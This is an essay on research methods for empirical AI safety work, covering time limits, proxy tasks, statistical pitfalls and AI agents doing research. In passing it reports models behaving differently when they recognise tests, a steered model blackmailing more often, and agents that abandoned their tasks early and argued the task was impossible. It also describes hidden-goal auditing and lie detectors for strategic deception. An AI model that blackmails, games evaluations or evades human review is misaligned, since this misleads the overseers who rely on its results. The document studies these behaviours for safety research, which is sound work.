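Perez gives rough weights to the qualities of the strong collaborators he has worked with. Implementation speed gets 45%, "ability to get things to work" 25%, setting the direction of the project 20%, clear communication 5%, and everything else, such as being a good teammate, 5%.

In Perez's example of doing very well, he and a collaborator agree on an idea one day and she tells him the next day whether it worked. Besides writing code quickly, implementation speed includes designing the smallest experiment that tests an idea, producing more results than fit into a weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes, and asking for help as soon as she notices that she is slow. She should put speed ahead of tidy code until the mess starts to slow the project down. The 25% is for finding out why an idea didn't work at first, fixing it, and, between meetings, choosing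 next steps that Perez would have endorsed.

These weights describe what one supervisor wants on his own projects, and he says they vary with a person's role. He weights execution more heavily for beginners because he often chooses the direction himself. He expects most people to become good or great on these criteria within 6 to 18 months, and says he was bad at implementation speed about six months into research.

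### When an agent writes the code

The commenter who asked Perez whether speed still matters was thinking of implementation speed. Suppose the newcomer spends two hours of her day reading results, one hour deciding what to do and five hours writing code. If an agent does the coding in one hour, a round takes four hours instead of eight, and she can do two a day if her runs are short. Even if the agent took no time, each round would still take her three hours, so she could work at most 2.7 times as fast as before. To go faster than that, she would have to read and decide more quickly, or hand over those tasks too.

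In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents entire research projects. They took the research questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage, and the original papers' authors reviewed the papers the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering, including managing hundreds of hours of GPU time, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Both of the agents' papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

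The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches, but abandoned them too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build couldn't exist.

The agents seem to have taken the guides' advice literally. They tried their most ambitious idea first, with a quick, simple test, and dropped it when it failed. But their tests used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets that couldn't support the conclusion. If an idea would raise a score from 45% to 55%, a researcher who tries it on 50 examples with and 50 without will see a clear difference only about one time in six. A failed test this small is a poor reason to reject an idea unless the idea has to produce a huge effect.

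The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team also disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, though that agent used its whole budget in just over two days, while the earlier agents had left more than half of theirs unused.

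Agents do much better when a problem comes with a score. In the study by Wen and colleagues, nine agents worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23%. In the August study, Chen and colleagues had five agents at a time work on reducing one failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

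Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Their 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. The experiment is better evidence for fast feedback than for the quality of the agents' ideas, because half-hour training runs and a reliable score let many attempts beat one careful proposal.

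The two studies differ on whether people still need to choose the direction. Wen and colleagues' agents improved faster and further when each started from a different assigned direction. In Chen and colleagues' study, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that didn't. In both studies, though, people decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and no agent can test a fix for those in half an hour.

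Checking is the other job that remains, and software companies already face it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief set a goal of doubling code changes per engineer within a year by using AI. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Changes per reviewer also doubled, automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. Engineers didn't undo changes more often than before, so the lighter review did no visible harm. The company is an unusually favourable case, though, because it gave staff unlimited AI tools and encouraged them to experiment.

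*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp of developers that sees human review as the obstacle to faster work and another that wants people accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM belongs to the first camp, and its instructions to agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

A new researcher who adopts that rule has less protection than a software company, which finds out about a bad change when customers complain or a service goes down. If her sorting script counts polite refusals as lies, she gets a plausible percentage and no sign that it is wrong. Karpathy's warning about silent failure therefore applies once an agent writes her analysis code.

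She can test the script with his known-answer checks instead of reading every line. She might give it 20 replies she has labelled herself, then a batch from a model told to always lie and a batch from one told never to lie. If the script doesn't report a lying rate close to 100% for the first model and 0% for the second, she should read the replies before trusting its other numbers. She should decide the expected answers herself, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding.

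## Stages, time limits and when to stop

Even a researcher who gets trustworthy results every day has to decide how long to stay with a project. She can use Steinhardt's ordering rule to choose the next step from a list, but at the start she often has no list. Nanda thinks junior researchers get stuck at this point because they misjudge what stage they are at. They believe they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next experiment, and they feel bad about having neither, though this is normal so early.

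### Nanda's four stages

He divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. *Ideation* means choosing a problem, which can take a long search, or no time if a mentor supplies one. For a first project or two, he suggests relying on a mentor and reading only a few key papers, because a literature is easier to learn after some hands-on work.

*Exploration* is for gathering information. Suppose the newcomer has chosen to study evaluation awareness but has no claim to test. She reads transcripts, plots whatever she can count, tries odd prompts, and keeps a document of the most interesting results to help her spot connections. If she hasn't learned anything lately, she should change what she is doing. The typical mistake is to wait for a clear goal, thinking she is already in the next stage. Another is to hold out for the perfect experiment. She can move on once she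 can write down a specific claim, such as that the model recognises her test by its unnaturally tidy inbox, and say what evidence would count against it.

The *understanding* stage is for finding out whether the hypothesis is true, and the usual mistake is to believe it too soon. Nanda designs experiments by imagining a world in which the hypothesis is true and working out what else would follow. If the model recognizes tests by their tidy inboxes, then cluttering the inbox should make it remark on tests less often, and tidying a real user's inbox should make it do so more often. The researcher will sometimes go back to exploring for a while after odd results. She leaves this stage when the evidence has fairly well convinced her that the hypothesis is true or that it is false.

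In *distillation* the researcher reduces the work to a few claims, strengthens the evidence until it would persuade a sceptical stranger, and writes it up. One mistake is to treat the writing as a chore for the last few days. Nanda tells the people he supervises to begin about a month before a conference deadline. The opposite mistake is to plan the paper from the start and choose questions that reviewers will like. Writing often exposes a gap that sends the researcher back a stage or two, which Nanda doesn't count as failure.

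Perez's three modes, exploration, execution and writing, largely match the last three of these stages. He advises switching modes when the returns diminish, while Nanda's signs for moving on depend on what the researcher now knows. The two criteria can conflict. On day nine the newcomer may still be learning a lot from transcripts although she has had a testable claim since day four. By Nanda's criterion she should start testing, but by Perez's she could carry on reading. If she is learning nothing and still has no claim, she should move on by Perez's criterion but hasn't met Nanda's condition for the next stage. A time limit is most useful in that second case, because she has to decide when it runs out.

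### Fixing the date in advance

*Time-boxing* a piece of work means setting a time limit in advance and deciding at the end whether to continue. Nanda tells beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and after that to work in sprints of one to two weeks. Nanda advises them to review each sprint when it ends and switch projects unless the current one is going very well. Most people instead continue a project by default.

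The Google DeepMind interpretability team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if there are no promising signs. During those weeks a researcher may follow her curiosity without worrying about usefulness, but at least every few days she should ask what the big idea is and whether she has been sidetracked. At the end she has to show that her findings have a measurable effect, preferably while talking to someone outside the project. If she can't but wants to continue, the team recommends setting a second period and never a third. They warn that without a rule like this, a project can take up many months.

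The team gives no calculation for the two weeks and says the right length depends on how long experiments take and how many people are involved. A rough model shows what else it depends on. Suppose a share $s$ of the directions open to the newcomer would lead somewhere. A good one can produce its first promising result at any moment, and does so after $m$ weeks on average. Each direction costs a week to set up, and she abandons it after $T$ further weeks without a promising result. The chance that any one direction pays off in time is

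$$p = s\,(1 - e^{-T/m})$$

and the average time she spends on it, in weeks, is

$$1 + (1-s)\,T + s\,m\,(1 - e^{-T/m}).$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the average number of weeks until her first promising result.

| Weeks before she gives up ($T$) | 1 in 5 directions good, result after 2 weeks | 1 in 5 good, result after 8 weeks | 4 in 5 good, result after 8 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
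| 1 | 25 weeks | 85 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 2 | 23 | 67 | 16 |
| 4 | 26 | 61 | 14 |
| 8 | 40 | 67 | 13 |

The inputs are invented, but they show when a two-week limit makes sense. It is the best of the four when most directions fail and good ones can be recognized quickly. When recognizing a good one takes eight weeks, a four-week limit is better, though a two-week limit takes only about a tenth more time. Long limits are clearly better only when most directions are good, since the researcher then gains little by switching.

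The first row shows that a time limit can be too short. Even where results come quickly, a one-week limit is slightly worse than a two-week limit, and where results come slowly and most directions fail, it adds 18 weeks. The AI agents that dropped reasonable research ideas within hours needed a minimum time as much as a maximum. A researcher can use her time limit as both by deciding not to quit before it ends unless she finds a definite reason.

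### The proxy task and the North Star

At the end of the period, the Google DeepMind team wants the researcher to have a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal she can't yet test directly. The team calls that goal the *North Star*, a stepping stone towards making advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. A matching proxy task is trying to suppress that difference in one current model that shows it. The researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 were working on a proxy task like this, since they ultimately need a method that works on more capable future models.

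The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would make a researcher believe she had made progress towards the North Star. They learned to ask this from their work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they tried to reduce these networks' approximation error, the information lost when a network rebuilds a model's activations from its components. The error fell but stayed above zero, and they couldn't say what the improvement meant for anything they wanted to do. They feel they learned little in the first six months about whether the technique could deliver what they hoped for. They learned much more from tasks with an outside standard. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable components would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and by and large it didn't.

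A proxy can also start out useful and become misleading. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". If 95 of a benchmark's 100 lies contain an admission, the detector scores 95% but misses the lies that matter most, those of a model that deceives strategically without announcing it. Further work to raise the score would only make the detector better at spotting admissions. This is an instance of *Goodhart's Law*, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. A sympathetic review, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, describes it as the main risk in the team's whole framework.

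The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could mislead them. They should ask what they would miss by looking only at this number, try the method on a different kind of data, and change the task when it no longer tracks the goal. The newcomer could collect lies in which the model never mentions lying and report the detector's score on those separately. The team also thinks it reasonable not to study lie detection until somebody finds better natural examples of deception.

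The team applies the same suspicion to work it admires. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Some successful solutions amounted to a clever text search, because the colleagues received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were plainly the suspicious ones used in training. This makes the study a less direct test of whether people can understand a model than it appears. The team doubts that such a search would work on a real case, but still credits the study with insights into finding hidden goals.

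When a project aims to explain something, the proxy can be a prediction that might turn out false. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team wants the researcher to state the prediction in terms of behaviour. "Steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this component matters causally and seems to represent tests", because the second statement already relies on the interpretation the researcher is checking.

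### Two projects that used proxies differently

Casademunt and Juang's project, which removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning, had its proxy task from the start. Their broad aim was to improve how developers fine-tune models. Their North Star was to control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data, such as hints that could let a capable model tell it is in training. The proxy task was the hardest version of this problem, in which every training example contained the cue.

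The task and the goal stayed the same while the methods and datasets changed, so the researchers could easily tell what to drop and test the next method against the same standard. Their success is a reason to expect the approach to work on real data that nobody can clean. It is a weaker reason to expect the approach to work on cues that nobody has identified, since the method needs to know which concepts to remove.

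In another project that the Google DeepMind team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin began with only a topic: what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They took text written by a reasoning model and measured, word by word, how far that model's predictions differed from those of its base model. The large differences clustered at the start of certain sentences, often ones beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders an earlier step. When they had the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well.

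This led them to hypothesize that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to trigger backtracking now and then through a steering vector. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

They defined their proxy task (recovering that performance with as little help from the reasoning model as possible) only after they had the idea. The team accepts this for exploratory work, and it is more defensible than it sounds because the hybrid could easily have done no better than the base model. A researcher who picks a test after seeing the results needs to make sure the test can fail. In a third project, a steering vector changed whether a model admitted to not knowing something. That team notes that there are many ways to find such a vector, but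 they found this one interesting because the search that produced it made no reference to refusing questions.

As a compromise, the team often recommends that early-stage researchers choose a *tentative* proxy task, work on it for a few days and then reconsider it. The team took this approach with the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro. One tentative task was to find strange behaviour, and they found the model writing "My trust in reality is fading" in apparent frustration. Another was to look for evaluation awareness. They found the work much less productive before they had a goal.

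### Exploring for a month or two at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey, whose five-person team at Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5, described a looser way of working to the Google DeepMind team. His group picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries things (probes, steering, inserting words into the model's responses) until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before then, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The Sonnet work began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed more.

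Christina Lu led a longer example, one of Lindsey's MATS projects. It started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chat model plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They then noticed that the direction along which their activations varied most seemed to track how much the model was behaving as the Assistant. This led to measurable questions, such as whether keeping the model's activations high along this direction would make it harder to trick into harmful answers without reducing its abilities. The DeepMind authors think the project might have made no progress if it had needed a proxy task from the start.

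They accept two reasons for the exception. The first is that Lindsey's group is often the first to look inside a new frontier model and has data that outsiders can't get, so it has a high chance of finding something interesting. This matches the last column of the table, where most directions are good and the best limit is about eight weeks. The second is research taste, the ability to tell which threads are worth following, which further raises the share of good directions. They don't expect either reason to apply to many of their readers. A newcomer working on a small open model that hundreds of people have already studied is probably closer to one of the first two columns.

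### Do time limits rule out major discoveries?

The model behind the table gives every promising result the same value, a premise that critics of the Google DeepMind approach reject. A two-week limit keeps 63% of the good directions that take two weeks on average to show something, but only 4% of those that take a year. If the year-long directions include most of the great discoveries, a field that follows the rule will work quickly but miss most of those discoveries.

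The longest objection under the post comes from a commenter whom others in the thread call Richard. He argues that important science is often driven by open-ended curiosity, and that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from it. He writes that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. He wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He also fears that goals such as stopping models from acting differently in tests will drift into gathering evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

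Newton and Darwin show that great discoveries can come without a plan for their use, but not how often unplanned work produces one, because people who follow their curiosity for ten years and find nothing don't become famous. One commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Another asked whether curiosity had also driven AI forward and created the danger. Richard answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aside to chase measurable scores. He conceded that it is easy to fit such a story to the past.

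David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks, gave a gentler defence of curiosity when the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop asked for his opinion of the post. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) recalls that Galileo improved the spyglass from three-fold to twenty-fold magnification and showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, for which they doubled his salary. Bau wrote that Galileo then pointed it at the sky out of curiosity. A reader objected that Galileo hoped to settle a debate about whether the Earth moves and wasn't idly curious. Bau agreed and edited the essay.

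With that correction, Galileo's case is a poor argument against time limits, because he had a good question and a new instrument, and looking up took little effort. It is a better argument against demanding a practical payoff in advance, because nobody at the time had a practical reason to look at Jupiter. The DeepMind authors would partly allow for this. They say that a researcher seeking scientific understanding has less need of a North Star but should still check her insights against an objective task.

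In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defends the full reverse-engineering that the DeepMind team gave up, for two reasons. First, understanding a model's mechanism can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, for example whether or not it is scheming. He compares this to using a debugger instead of print statements. Second, a researcher who knows why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters if future systems look very different.

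Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs good feedback, but thinks his already has it. One measure is whether an explanation of part of a network can replace that part without hurting performance. Another is whether a *circuit*, the set of components said to produce a behaviour, can still produce it when everything else is disabled. In 2022, a well-known circuit for one simple behaviour had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in small models trained from scratch to be readable, so the comparison is uneven.

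Gao and the Google DeepMind team disagree mainly about what to measure. Gao would measure how completely researchers understand a network, while the DeepMind team would judge even ambitious work by what it achieves on other tasks. By Gao's own account, every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding, so researchers use weaker ones. These leave plenty of room to improve, but the DeepMind team could answer that approximation error also kept improving while teaching them little. A commenter under Gao's post thinks "promising" should mean that a line of work could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, even if it looks very limited now. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both camps from the same month, says each is right about something and misses something.

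In a later critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh considers researchers caught between the camps. He imagines two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for moving a chosen metric. Working with internals is slow, and researchers who do it under the DeepMind approach have to compete on the second scoreboard with people who only write prompts. He argues that the surviving projects will be those that moved the metric, whether or not anybody learned anything. His example is a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its creators admit that the description may include things the activations don't contain, so he thinks the technique could fail on both scoreboards.

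The DeepMind authors partly answer this, since they don't ask explanatory projects to beat rival methods. Venhoff and Arcuschin needed to show that their account of reasoning was right, not that they had found the best way to compare models. But the DeepMind authors also think most safety-relevant contributions are about methods, because findings about today's models may not apply to later ones, and they insist that those projects include comparisons with simple baselines. Yogesh's warning therefore applies to much of the work they want to see. Whether that is a fault depends on the aim, since someone who needs to monitor a model next month has good reason to prefer whichever method catches more.

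### A check-in for the next researcher

The Google DeepMind authors respond to the charge that their approach trades breakthroughs for quick wins by writing, "We think this might be true!" They disagree with each other about how much to favour practical work, and they want some of the field to follow pure curiosity. But they expect the field to have too much curiosity-driven science relative to its value, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind. If so, the marginal researcher, meaning the next person deciding what to work on, does more good by moving towards practical goals, even though the field would suffer if everybody did.

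This reply depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and the authors are less sure of that. They call the objection that ambitious reverse-engineering might not be overcrowded fair and find it "pretty hard to tell", but their impression is that most people in the field aren't pragmatic in their sense. That was in December 2025, and their own post has urged people to switch approaches since then. The argument would weaken as more people switched.

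The other part of the reply is that two weeks is a check-in, when a researcher who still has ideas or sees progress can deliberately choose to carry on. She can also spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem, drop it, and spend the next two on another. Areas with slower experiments, such as designing new network architectures, need longer periods. This advice is softer than the rule of one extension at most, which applies to someone who has reached the end without a proxy task. Together, the two passages allow a long project provided it keeps producing something she can check.

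Very long projects can pass that test if they break into stages. The authors believe that long-term progress generally does, and Gao's circuits, which have shrunk by orders of magnitude since 2022, suggest that even ambitious work can. A project like Darwin's would fare worst at the check-in if it had produced nothing testable for years. The authors accept this drawback because they think that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which idea is great, and that many researchers persist too long with unproductive threads. They suggest that researchers who have explored several times without confirming anything interesting spend some time on projects with the proxy task fixed from the start, to build the skills that make later exploration more productive.

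## What a quick result does and does not show

A researcher who decides every two weeks whether to continue a project relies mostly on quick results, which can mislead her in two ways. A *false positive* is a useless idea that seems to work, usually because she tried many versions and one did well by chance. A *false negative* is a good idea that seems to fail because the prompt was poor, the model was too small or she never found the right settings. She tends to discover false positives when she builds on them and the result doesn't work, but she usually misses false negatives because she drops the idea and does something else.

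### Twenty attempts and one success

The 5th or 20th attempt, which Perez says in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* may be the first to work, can also succeed by luck. Suppose the newcomer tries 20 instructions that might make a model own up to its mistakes in her inbox scene. She calls an instruction a success if it beats the plain prompt by a margin that a useless instruction would reach only 5% of the time. If all 20 are useless and the results are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is

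$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

If a researcher tests five useless instructions independently, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one appears to work is 23%. If she compares 20 instructions with a single run of the plain prompt, the results aren't independent, and an unluckily low score on that run will make several instructions look good at once.

Suppose one instruction in 20 really works, and a working one passes her test 80% of the time. A batch of 20 then produces 0.8 real successes and 0.95 false ones on average, so slightly under half of her successes are real.

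The remedy is to retest each winner on questions that played no part in choosing it. A useless instruction passes both tests only 0.25% of the time, while a working one passes both 64% of the time, and 93% of the instructions that pass both are effective. This adds little work, because on average she has to retest fewer than two of the 20. Perez's guide has no such step, but his advice to test on 300 to 1,000 examples often leaves the rest of a dataset free for it. If a winner does badly and she rewords it, she needs new questions for the next check, because the old ones have now influenced her choice.

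The second run also gives her a fairer estimate of the effect's size. If all 20 instructions had a true honesty rate of 50% and she measured each on 300 separate replies, the best one would score about 55% on average. On fresh replies, that instruction would average 50%.

She could instead set a stricter threshold for the first run, as Nanda recommends in his advice on writing papers. He thinks anyone exploring should doubt a result unless its p-value, the chance that noise alone would produce a result at least as strong, is below 0.001. He cites a count by Gordon and colleagues of 103 attempts to repeat findings in psychology. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and those between 0.005 and 0.05 only 28%.

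The results are similar in the newcomer's example. Only 24% of her successes with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 would be real, compared with 93% of those below 0.001. The strict threshold of 0.001 is therefore as reliable as a repeat on fresh data. But with the same number of replies per run, only 27% of working instructions would meet it, while 64% would pass the repeat. Repeating the winners is therefore better unless she can make the first run much larger.

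### Exploring and confirming

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on how she will use it. In his post on mindset, *My Research Process*, Nanda allows a researcher who is exploring to believe false things for a while, provided she moves fast and keeps trying to refute them. She can spend an afternoon on a single prompt. He warns against too much scepticism at this stage, because she has to follow unproven hunches to design good experiments. He also thinks she should usually assign most of her probability to an explanation she hasn't thought of yet.

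One guide calls for numbers once a researcher is testing a specific claim. A researcher who has to rely on individual examples should draw them at random, because it is easy to pick favorable ones without noticing. The guide makes an exception for claims that something exists, where one trustworthy example is enough.

Nanda's impression is that at least half of all papers are "basically useless" because their authors weren't sceptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested. The newcomer's winning instruction might have such an explanation. If it makes replies longer, her sorting model may find more sentences that look like admissions, even though the model writing the replies is no more honest. She could check by comparing replies of similar length, or by reading 30 random ones. In his 2024 review of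 *Touch reality as soon as possible*, Chan wrote that even a technique that works reliably may not work for the reason people think.

Nanda also tells researchers to record which results came before they formed a claim and which came after, since a successful prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. He adds that a prediction once misled him in his own work. Before he had the key evidence, he worked out what algorithm a small network would learn, and the evidence seemed to confirm it. Later research found that the network used a different algorithm from the same area of mathematics. He therefore likes to confirm an important result by a second method. He suggests that, before writing a paper, researchers re-implement the critical experiments and verify at least three-quarters of those the paper mentions.

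Researchers studying evaluation awareness can easily confuse exploring with confirming. A researcher who tries steering vectors until one produces blackmail has chosen it by the result she wanted to measure, which is fine for exploring. To confirm the finding, she could follow Lindsey's rule of tuning only to suppress test recognition, and use one set of scenarios for tuning and another for measuring misbehaviour.

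### When a quick test pays

Quick tests also lead researchers to reject some good ideas. Whether a test is still worth running depends on how much building time it saves and how valuable a missed success would have been.

Let $q$ be the chance that an idea is good and $B$ the number of days it takes to build. Let $V$ be the value of success, measured as the number of days of ordinary work the researcher would give up for it. If she builds the idea without testing it, she gains $qV - B$ on average. A quick test costs $c$ days, misses a good idea with probability $\mathrm{FN}$ and passes a useless one with probability $\mathrm{FP}$. If she builds only what passes, she gains

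$$q(1-\mathrm{FN})(V-B) - (1-q)\,\mathrm{FP}\,B - c.$$

Write $P = q(1-\mathrm{FN}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{FP}$ for the chance that an idea passes. Subtracting $qV - B$ gives the advantage of testing first:

$$(1-P)B - c - q\,\mathrm{FN}\,V.$$

The three terms are the building time she saves, the cost of the test and the value of the good ideas she loses.

Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being good and takes 40 days to build, and a two-day test misses 30% of good ideas and passes 10% of useless ones. Then $P$ is 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22, and testing first gains

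$$31.2 - 2 - 0.06V \text{ days}.$$

If success is worth 200 days, she gains 17.2 days by testing. Above about 487 days, she does better to build without testing.

The loss above that point comes from dropping ideas that fail the test. A failed test lowers the chance that an idea is good from 20% to 7.7%. If success is worth 1,000 days, a 7.7% chance is still worth 77 days, well above the 40 days it takes to build the idea. She should build it whatever the result, so there is no reason to run the test.

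It is often better to retry a failed idea with a different prompt or model. The last column of the table assumes that she retries once, that the second test is independent of the first and has the same error rates, and that she builds the idea if it passes either test.

| Value of success (days) | Build without testing | Test once | Test again after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −20 | 3 | 1 |
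| 200 | 0 | 17 | 19 |
| 500 | 60 | 59 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 129 | 165 |
| 2,000 | 360 | 269 | 347 |

The second try is worthwhile once success is worth about 150 days. Two tests by the same person will share some mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller than the table suggests.

Critics of short time limits worry most about ideas that rarely succeed but would be very valuable if they did. Suppose the chance of success is 2% instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged. Testing then does harm only if success is worth more than about 5,600 days. At that point the expected payoff, $qV$, is 112 days, compared with 97 in the first example. A small chance of a large payoff therefore justifies skipping the test only if the expected payoff is also at least two and a half to three times the cost of building. A researcher's guess at $V$ is least reliable for these ideas.

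The false-negative rate matters more than how rare good ideas are. Consider again an idea with a 20% chance of being good, but assume that a good idea works in only one quick implementation out of five, as could easily happen with a new training method. The quick test is then the best choice only when success is worth between 170 and 208 days. Below 170, neither testing nor building is worthwhile. Building without a test becomes worthwhile above 200 and is better than testing first above 208. The AI agents that dropped reasonable research ideas within hours were probably running tests like this.

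A researcher can lower the false-negative rate by first running her code on a case where the method is known to work. Before the newcomer concludes that steering can't suppress test recognition, she could check that the same script makes GPT-2 Small more cheerful. If it doesn't, she has found a bug but learned nothing yet about test recognition. Nanda similarly urges care with negative results in papers, because a project can fail through incompetence or bad luck. A reader can't conclude much from a failure without some evidence that the researchers were competent.

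### How hard to try the simple method

The guides say little about how much effort to put into a simple method before concluding that it has failed. The closest thing to a standard is Google DeepMind's advice to "spend a few days" on prompting, steering and probes. Perez gives amounts, such as 10 to 100 chat messages, but no score at which to stop. Nanda asks for the strongest possible baselines and notes that a rival method can improve a lot with tuned settings, better prompts or some supporting code. He also warns that researchers naturally put more work into their own exciting method than into a boring one.

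A workable rule is to give both methods the same number of tries. If a newcomer tries 50 combinations of layer and strength for a steering vector, she should also try about 50 wordings of a prompt, choose the best of each on the same examples, and compare the two winners once on fresh data. If she tries only one prompt and skips the fresh data, steering gets an advantage from luck alone. Suppose the prompt and every steering setting have a true score of 50%, each is tested on 300 replies, and the results are independent. The best of the 50 settings would then beat the prompt by about 6.5 points on average. Fresh data removes this advantage but not the real improvement that comes from tuning, so she needs the equal number of tries as well. She should also count hours, because a script can try 50 settings overnight, while writing 50 good prompts takes a day or two.

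Weak baselines can make a method look better than it is, as happened with sparse autoencoders. Earlier papers had reported that probes trained on a sparse autoencoder's components did better than ordinary probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two on a large set of datasets, concentrating on difficult conditions, where sparse autoencoders seemed most likely to help. With stronger baselines, the earlier advantages proved "illusory". The researchers had themselves reached some conclusions in favour of sparse autoencoders, which they had to reverse after adding proper baselines. They do report a slight improvement over baselines in standard conditions with newer designs.

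They also describe a 2025 result in the other direction, in which modified sparse autoencoder probes beat the baselines on safety-relevant datasets. But the modified probes read many tokens while the baseline probes read only one, so the extra tokens may explain the advantage. Google DeepMind mentions another partial exception, in which sparse autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information but still lost on English-only data.

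Better prompts can also reverse a comparison between models. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests, with five ways of prompting. Using the best prompt instead of HELM's standard one changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.3% to 80.6% and overtook OpenAI's o3 Mini. Small open models improved most, while o3 Mini was relatively insensitive to the prompt. Giving every model the same fixed prompt therefore understated the performance of some models more than others.

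Unequal effort can be accidental. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. The leaderboard lets developers supply their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults changed that model's rank meaningfully. The paper concludes that even a "well-meaning developer" who reports the prompt that worked best in development can distort the ranking.

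The newcomer's sorting model also has a prompt, and its wording can affect her conclusions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to models that grade other models' answers, using 100 samples per task and averaging over three separate sets. When the task was to judge whether factual answers were correct, models changed places in the ranking in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings. The average rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For open-ended conversation, the ranking never changed. The difference may partly depend on how close the models were, since small changes in wording can swap two nearly equal models. The newcomer can run her sorting model with three wordings and check whether her preferred inbox instruction wins under all of them.

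### Rare and hidden failures

Safety researchers often need to know whether a model ever does something terrible, and a quick test is much worse at answering that than at showing whether a method works on average.

Suppose the newcomer's instruction raises the share of honest replies from 90% to 95%, but also makes the model more likely to delete evidence when it predicts nobody will notice, from once in 10,000 conversations to once in 1,000. With 300 test replies, she has only a 26% chance of seeing even one deletion. She would record a five-point improvement and probably miss that the worst failure had become ten times as common.

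If she sees no failures in $n$ independent replies, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. That is the rate $r$ at which the chance of seeing no failures, $(1-r)^n$, equals 5%. After 300 clean replies the limit is 1%, which would allow up to 10,000 failures in a million conversations. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, she would need 300,000 clean replies.

A detector for rare failures can also do well on a quick test and still raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a lie detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. On a quick test with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 97%. If one reply in 10,000 is a lie, a million replies contain 100 lies, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 honest replies, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. A researcher planning to use such a detector should test it mainly on honest replies and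 report the false-alarm rate separately.

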